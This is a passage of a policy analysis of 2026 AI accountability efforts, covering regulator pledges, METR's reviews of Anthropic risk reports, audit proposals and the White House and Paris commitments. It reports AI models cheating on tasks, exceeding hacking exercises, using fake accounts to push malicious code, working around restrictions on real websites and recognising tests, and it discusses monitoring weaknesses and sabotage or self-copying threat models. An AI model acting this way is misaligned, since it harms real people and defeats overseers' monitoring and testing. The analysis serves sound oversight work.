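A regulator can also obtain voluntary pledges about existing legal duties. In October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, announced that ten AI companies had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised, for example, to explain more clearly how they use data, to make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and to assess their safeguards more rigorously.

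The Commissioner's office says it is monitoring their progress. Unlike the White House in 2023, it can also act if a company breaks its promise. British law already requires a company to have a lawful basis for training a model on personal data, and the office can demand information, order changes and impose fines. It has opened formal investigations into X and xAI, neither of which is among the ten, over the Grok chatbot's use of personal data and its potential to generate sexualised images.

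Under this arrangement, companies would gain little by withdrawing a pledge, because the legal duty would remain. But outsiders can't follow progress unless the regulator publishes each company's promises and deadlines. If it published only a favourable summary, the public would have to trust the regulator instead of the companies. That would be an improvement, but the public would still have no evidence of its own.

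### Does legal force make companies promise less?

Whether a fine deters false reports depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could avoid a $50 million delay by falsely reporting that it had followed its framework, with a 10% chance of being caught. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 would cost it $100,000 on average. A fine of 3% of revenue, the maximum under the EU's AI Act, would cost it $60 million on average, more than the delay. A lawsuit or a damaged reputation would add to the cost in either place, but California's fine alone is unlikely to change the decision. Even for the smallest company to which SB 53's main duties apply, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

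In Gujarat, more truthful audits reduced pollution where a regulator could already impose heavy penalties, which is some reason to expect legal force to help. No comparable evidence exists for AI. Nobody measured how often safety reports were false before these laws took effect, so nobody can show that the reports have become more accurate.

The evidence that companies promise less when the law backs their pledges is also incomplete. The clearest case is the disinformation code, where platforms cut their commitments just before auditors were due to check them. AI companies' revisions to their safety frameworks fit the pattern less well. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 made frameworks binding, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause, but OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, before California passed the law. Both companies gave competition as a reason, which may have mattered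 more to them than a $1 million fine.

Companies may also respond by saying less about the risks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception should reduce this danger, but cautious lawyers may still advise silence, and they can cite the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework and then disclosed that the model was at the High level, and a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

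SB 53 limits how far a company can retreat from its commitments, since every large developer's framework must cover certain subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk and its protection of model weights. But the law doesn't set the thresholds, so a company can still cover a required subject while weakening its commitments on it. Regulators could discourage vague wording by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Judges tend to be more reluctant to do this when the result is a fine, so it would be safer for the law to require specific wording, with named tests and dates.

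## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A reviewer who works from public documents has to trust that the company left out nothing important. In 2026 the testing nonprofit METR could check this for one Anthropic risk report, because Anthropic let it read the internal version, only part of which was public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but did not agree that the report had shown this.

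### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second of the regular risk reports that the company's framework requires, came out on 14 August. It is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had by 15 July. METR reviewed the part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The worry is that a misaligned model working inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic examined eight ways this could happen, such as a model doing poor safety research on purpose, hiding a back door in code for a later model to use, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. The most capable models the report covered were Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls "Model 2".

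Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in the February report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers. To reach this rating, Anthropic considered how likely each kind of misalignment was to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company was to prevent that harm. It acknowledged that it had already seen misalignment in its models, but expected little catastrophic harm from the kinds it knew about. It thought severe misalignment across a wide range of situations was very unlikely to have escaped its notice.

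Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. If a model could plan harm without leaving traces, Anthropic's failure to find any would be weak evidence that it had no such plans. Anthropic listed this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

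### What METR could see, and on whose terms

Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on the internal report and call it "relatively lightweight". METR had more material a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it read redacted and unredacted drafts and Anthropic's internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff.

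Anthropic could veto publication of the October 2026 review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. The published review was critical, so Anthropic evidently didn't use its veto to suppress bad news this time. A veto still makes a series of published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether a company has blocked others.

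Money seems to have been less of a problem than control. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for a larger assessment that it published in November, although it got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

### Why METR agreed

METR's best guess was that the July models posed a low risk, as Anthropic had claimed. But it thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

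A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If the next model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out the plan and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises to 2%. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence about later models, and Anthropic had already released one, Opus 5, before the review appeared.

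METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed another section of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It relied on its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In both cases, saying only that METR agreed the risk was low would give the report more credit than METR did.

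### What the public version left out

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusion, but weak monitoring would damage Anthropic's case.

Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would probably attempt harm several times, that many of these attempts would be on systems the company monitored, and that the company would catch at least one. If a model makes ten attempts, 80% of them on monitored systems, and the monitors catch half of those, each attempt has a 40% chance of discovery and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. If the monitors catch only 5% of the attempts on monitored systems, the chance of discovery falls to 4% per attempt and about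 34% overall. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a model that had worked out which systems were unmonitored could make all ten attempts there.

The public version also contained some warning signs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on it, discusses a case where unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The cybersecurity blog post mentions that the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

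The public and internal versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly passed that point. METR calculated from internal figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's framework uses a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

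In both sections, the internal version was less reassuring than the public one. Two sections of one company's report are a small sample, and Anthropic had reasons other than embarrassment to withhold material, since some of it could help attackers or competitors. But the company decided what to leave out, so a reviewer who sees only the public version should expect it to be somewhat flattering. This applies to the Future of Life Institute's grades and to Wang and colleagues' scores. Marking down only Anthropic would be unfair, because the gap between internal and public documents might be larger at other companies, and outsiders know about Anthropic's only because it allowed an outside review.

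Preparing for an outside reviewer can also reveal things the company had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. While gathering records to share with METR in August, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had overlooked. They then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

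### More access, more redactions

Five days before METR published its October review, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team would get access much like that of employees, and METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators company equipment and desks but kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication.

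The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They could freely publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

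The verdict was better informed than in October, but the public had less chance to check it. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which parts of the argument they are taking on trust. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and assessed whether the cuts were justified. Other reviewers could copy this safeguard with little effort.

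Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its framework, responded to the November assessment on X. According to Brinsa, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. That is a serious reason if one thinks AI development is already moving too fast, but it is also convenient, because almost any detailed evidence about a company's progress would be useful to its rivals.

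### Three jobs for a reviewer

People often use "auditing" for any of three jobs a reviewer may be doing, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

| Job | Evidence needed | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the company followed its framework | Dated records of tests, decisions and safeguards | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Check that a claim about risk is justified | The full argument, the data behind it and any evidence against it | Whether the company kept its other promises |
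| Test the model directly | Access to the model | Whether it behaves the same way outside the test |

METR's October review judged Anthropic's August risk report far from adequate. Whether Anthropic had complied with its own rules was a separate question, and one part of it was easy to check. Anthropic had promised to publish a risk report at least every six months, and it kept that promise by publishing the August report 171 days after the previous one, which came out on 24 February.

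### Checking compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside organisation should regularly check whether a company follows its framework. The paper deliberately excludes assessments of whether the framework is any good, which it calls adequacy reviews, and sets out three versions of the proposal.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
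|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm with subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, system documentation and staff interviews | Also technical evidence, such as monitoring systems and code |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
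| If the company falls short | Nothing has to wait | Certain actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be nearly worthless to outsiders, because a company that ignored its framework could pass as easily as one that followed it, and the public wouldn't learn the result. Adding internal records and interviews matters most, because reviewers can't begin to verify compliance without them.

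In the more ambitious versions, the reviewer first turns the framework into a list of specific checks, which auditors call controls. "Publish a risk report every three to six months" becomes a check on dates. A promise to monitor models adequately is much harder to convert, because somebody has to decide which systems count, how many dangerous actions the monitors should catch and who tests them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers should flag any promise too vague to check, so that the company can rewrite it. Flagging these promises may be the most useful part of a first review.

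Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too generous, especially if it also sells the client other services. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because their pay depends on the company releasing its model. Private interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help, though at a small company it may be obvious who talked. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both promised such reviews by the time Homewood and colleagues wrote.

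### Judging whether a risk claim is justified

A reviewer assessing a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" has to judge, without a checklist, whether the evidence supports it, and readers need to know how thorough the review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the levels in between, they see more and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

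The level describes how much confidence the audit can support, not how safe the company is. A company with a bad result at AAL-3 might be safer than one with a good result at AAL-1. The labels would still stop companies from presenting very different kinds of review as equivalent. METR's October review would rank low because METR worked entirely from a document that Anthropic had written. The November assessment would rank higher because it used interviews and internal data, but METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

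In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI auditor has to help invent the standard for assessing a company's argument while assessing it, whereas a financial auditor can apply accounting rules that took generations to develop.

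Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public so that many researchers can argue over it. This seems right wherever publication is safe. Anthropic's report helped by dividing its case into eight claims that critics could attack separately. But public debate would have missed the withheld examples, which were among the evidence that most affected METR's view of the monitoring.

### Testing the models directly

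In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One set of tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

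No company could have improved these numbers by publishing a longer report, which is an advantage over most of the scoring exercises since 2023. A single grade for each company can also mislead, since Google's two models are 55 percentage points apart and Gemini 4 Neon is only seven points behind the leader.

The tracker can't establish whether a company followed its framework. Its rankings also don't directly measure danger, since cheating on a task is very different from sabotaging a laboratory. Once the scenarios are well known, a company might train a model to do well on them without making it more honest elsewhere. Outsiders can test only the models they can access, so they could not have examined Anthropic's Model 2, the most capable model in the risk report.

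Governments sometimes get earlier or less restricted access. On 4 August, ten days before Anthropic published its risk report, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise it had given Mythos 5 with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic had not yet examined the records of these runs when it published the risk report, so its own assessment did not take the institute's evidence into account.

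### When a model suspects a test

All of these tests share the weakness that the model may recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model that suspects a test without being sure of it may behave just as it otherwise would, but testers can't easily find out whether it does. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave there about 19% of the time, more than ten times as often.

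Looking only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion would leave about 20 runs out of 500. If the model behaved well in all 20, the true rate of misbehaviour when it isn't suspicious could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The model might also have had suspicions in those runs that it didn't express.

XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at noticing the test. METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment.

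Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. In the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A bad test result can therefore be misleading too, although the damage in these incidents was real.

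Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and companies can let outsiders study records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Studying those records requires the kind of internal access that METR got in the autumn, so direct testing can't entirely replace an inside reviewer.

### Who is qualified, and who is independent?

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Few organisations meet both requirements. Homewood and colleagues rate specialist testing firms such as METR highly for their knowledge of AI, but note that these firms have no experience of compliance reviews. The big accounting firms have plenty of that experience but little knowledge of frontier models. A joint team would have both, but it would cost more, and the firms might blame each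 other for mistakes.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR fails on independence, staffing and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But unlike a bank, which can't ask its supervisor to leave, Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

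The criticism of METR's authority seems correct. METR has shown more independence than its circumstances would suggest, since it has twice told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But it would be unwise to rely on this indefinitely, because a reviewer that needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to soften its findings, even if the company doesn't pay it.

Staffing may be the harder problem. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the November assessment for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to study one question at one company. Doing the same for five companies every quarter would take about 550 person-weeks a year, the work of a dozen people. Anthropic's August report covered three broad dangers, so a full programme might need three dozen. That is a small number by accounting standards, but AI companies compete for people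 with the same skills. Companies that signed the 2026 White House accord also face a deadline for engaging outside auditors. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wide doubts about the science of these evaluations and the field's independence.

One proposed remedy is a standards body for the AI industry. It could license reviewers, specify what companies must show them, and require every published review to disclose the reviewer's access, funding and any redactions in a standard format. It could also collect fees from all the companies and assign reviewers itself, much as the economists did in Gujarat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, and a standards body would be well placed to maintain such tests.

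Much would depend on who controlled it. The Global Network Initiative has member companies on its board and has tended to pass all of them in its assessments. By contrast, after the Enron scandal, the US Congress created a board outside the accounting profession in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, with power to punish them. An AI body run by its members would probably be quicker to set up, but it would have trouble disciplining a reviewer for being too lenient with a member.

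The body might also set standards too early. If it certified today's alignment tests, companies could earn an official certificate with models that pass because they recognise the tests. Rules on access, redactions and payment depend less on unsettled science, so the body could start with those.

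## The 2026 White House accord and the Paris Declaration

METR could read Anthropic's internal risk report because Anthropic chose to share it. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would have an outside auditor or evaluator check its safety controls. President Trump signed the document alongside their executives and called it "morally binding". Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

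The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later government statements list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the White House commitments of 2023 but did not sign this accord. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a Microsoft policy paper from December, calls for a stricter legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release, so Microsoft's absence probably doesn't mean that it wants less scrutiny.

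### Four layers of controls

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Its core is a list of four "layers of controls and audits". The table is based on a news agency's account of the text, which appeared in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal).

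| Layer | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that they do not hack |
| Internal team | "Empower" a team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside check | "Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work |
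| Board committee | Designate an independent committee of directors to receive reports from the staff, auditors and evaluators, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems |

The accord goes further than earlier voluntary texts in that companies promise to let an outsider check their safeguards. In 2023 companies promised to let outsiders test their models, and in Seoul they promised to explain "how, if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks. Most of the accord's commitments also require a definite action, such as designating a committee, rather than just an effort.

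The standard for the outside check is much weaker. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitor to read 5% of its AI agents' activity, and the monitor does so, the auditor could approve it without considering whether 5% is enough.

The promise about hacking is ambiguous in another way. Companies agree to have controls ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If this is a guarantee, a single intrusion breaks it. But if it only describes the purpose of the controls, a company whose models made many intrusions could still argue that it had kept its word.

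The signatories say the four layers will give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, but did not promise to publish anything. Staff and auditors report to the board committee, which has no duty to report to anyone outside the company, so customers would learn what the auditor found only if the company chose to tell them.

The companies didn't promise to slow down either, although several of their leaders had suggested before the meeting that frontier development should slow. The accord also omits the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards and acknowledged that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

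### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of a government task force met representatives of the six companies. The White House announced the results that evening. The table lists the five commitments that Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, with the evidence that would show whether a company had met each one.

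| Deadline and commitment | What would prove it | Who would see the proof | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety | A written mandate, a named head and a staff list | The company, unless it publishes them | Whether executives act on the team's warnings |
| 31 December 2026: hire an external auditor | A signed contract stating what the auditor may examine | The company and the auditor | How thorough the audit will be, when it will end and whether anyone will publish the result |
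| 31 December 2026: announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement itself | Everyone, if the announcement is public | Whether the planned controls are adequate and whether the company will build them on time |
| 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Approved standards, and records showing that staff apply them | The company, and the auditor if its contract allows | How demanding the minimum is |
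| 31 January 2027: try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Minutes of the meeting | The directors and senior staff | What the committee concluded and on what evidence |

None of these dates had passed by early December. The roadmap is the only item that a company must announce in order to deliver it. For the other four, the public may have only the company's own report that it met the deadline.

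Forming a team may require little change, since OpenAI, for example, already had an internal safety group. Getting executives to listen to the team is harder, and a company that ignored its team could still truthfully announce that it had one. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

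The September accord had the companies "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator. By December, they had agreed to "hire an external auditor", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. METR's November assessment of Anthropic would fit the September wording better, because METR took no payment for it. Neither version specifies the scope of the work, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm to look through public documents and organisation charts, which is the least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe.

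The scope of the controls has become vaguer. The September text named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The December statement refers to "critical areas", which are not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies must also produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year, which may fill part of the gap. But he also reports no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice, so a company could deliver its roadmap on time and still schedule the important work for years later.

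The board committee has the weakest deadline because the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, so a company that misses the date can say it tried. Even if the committee meets on time, it may have little to review. An auditor hired on 31 December would have had one month, while METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. Unless the company already had an outside evaluator at work, the committee's first review of compliance will probably depend on what the company's own staff tell it.

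News reports disagree on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but says the consequences of missing them, if any, are unknown. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding" and says the meeting "adds heft". Semafor's description seems closer to the truth. A deadline is still useful without a penalty, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, whereas before December a company could have answered that it was still looking.

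### The task force

Trump announced the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, in early October. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter.

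Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. The task force also decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules.

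Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. It is the closest thing the accord has to an official reviewer, and the 2023 commitments had no equivalent, but the accord gives it no right to see a company's records. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. That could make it easier to agree on one format for all six companies' reports, but it also puts a body that the companies run between them and their reviewer.

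### Incidents at Anthropic

The accord's promise about hacking followed several incidents that companies had disclosed, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Within two weeks of the signing, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

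In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

In another case, a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Gold reports that the incident prompted the task force's first action, a directive to AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. The task force's leaders added that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's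 vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The directive covers incidents that California's SB 53 does not, since that law generally covers only those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It is less clear what the government would do to a company that reported late, because the task force has made no new rules.

A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Suppose it takes 55 days to discover an incident and another five to report it. An order to report within a day of discovery would shorten the delay from 60 days to 56. Most of the improvement would have to come from better monitoring, which the accord's internal controls are supposed to provide. When the first reports arrive, the date of each incident will therefore matter as much as the date the company discovered it.

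A rising number of reports would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that models misbehave more often, that companies monitor them better, or that the directive has made companies more willing to report. Publishing the number of agent runs each company monitored would help distinguish these explanations.

### A review with secret terms

The government also reviews models through a separate arrangement. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for examining new models. Under the framework, developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep the framework secret.

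The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But companies had reason to think that refusing could have consequences. That summer the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout. De Mooy suspects that the companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

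She lists five things that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out:

- which models the review covers;
- how long it can last, and what happens when the time runs out;
- who gets early access to a model, and by what criteria (about 100 organisations had it, with no published criteria);
- how a developer can challenge a decision;
- what the public will learn, and when.

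De Mooy accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she argues that the government could keep its tests secret and still publish the rules, as it did for decades with export controls on encryption. It published the key lengths that triggered a review, so companies could tell whether a product needed one, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she proposes published capability thresholds, written reasons for each decision, and yearly figures on the number of models reviewed and the results.

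Without such figures, completing the review is almost no evidence that a model is safe. A company could truthfully advertise that its model had completed the government's 30-day review, but a reader wouldn't know whether the reviewers had found serious problems, whether the company had fixed them, or whether any model had ever failed.

This is unfortunate, because the reviewers may have better evidence than anyone else outside the companies. They can test a model before the public gets it and draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to publish some of its assessments, but a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop.

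### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. The governments included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, but not the United States or China. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the White House accord.

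The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is much longer than the accord and covers more subjects. Its verbs vary greatly in strength. The table lists what developers of frontier models pledged, from the firmest wording to the weakest.

| Wording | Subject | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Commit to implement" | Mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Having no such mechanism |
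| "Commit to disclose" | Their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Concealing a known risk, though the text sets no date and names no audience |
| "Committed to working on" | A clear governance structure with independent oversight | Doing no work on it |
| Commit to support "where appropriate" | Evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators | Refusing an evaluation that the company itself considers appropriate |
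| "Recognize the importance" | Continuous risk management, internal red-teaming and protection for internal researchers | Practically nothing |
| "Acknowledge" | The risk that people will remove a model's safeguards | Practically nothing |

The Paris Declaration's promise on independent evaluation is its most heavily qualified. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders evaluate its models could cite the last phrase to keep refusing. The accord has none of these qualifiers, so it is the better text for holding a company to independent evaluation.

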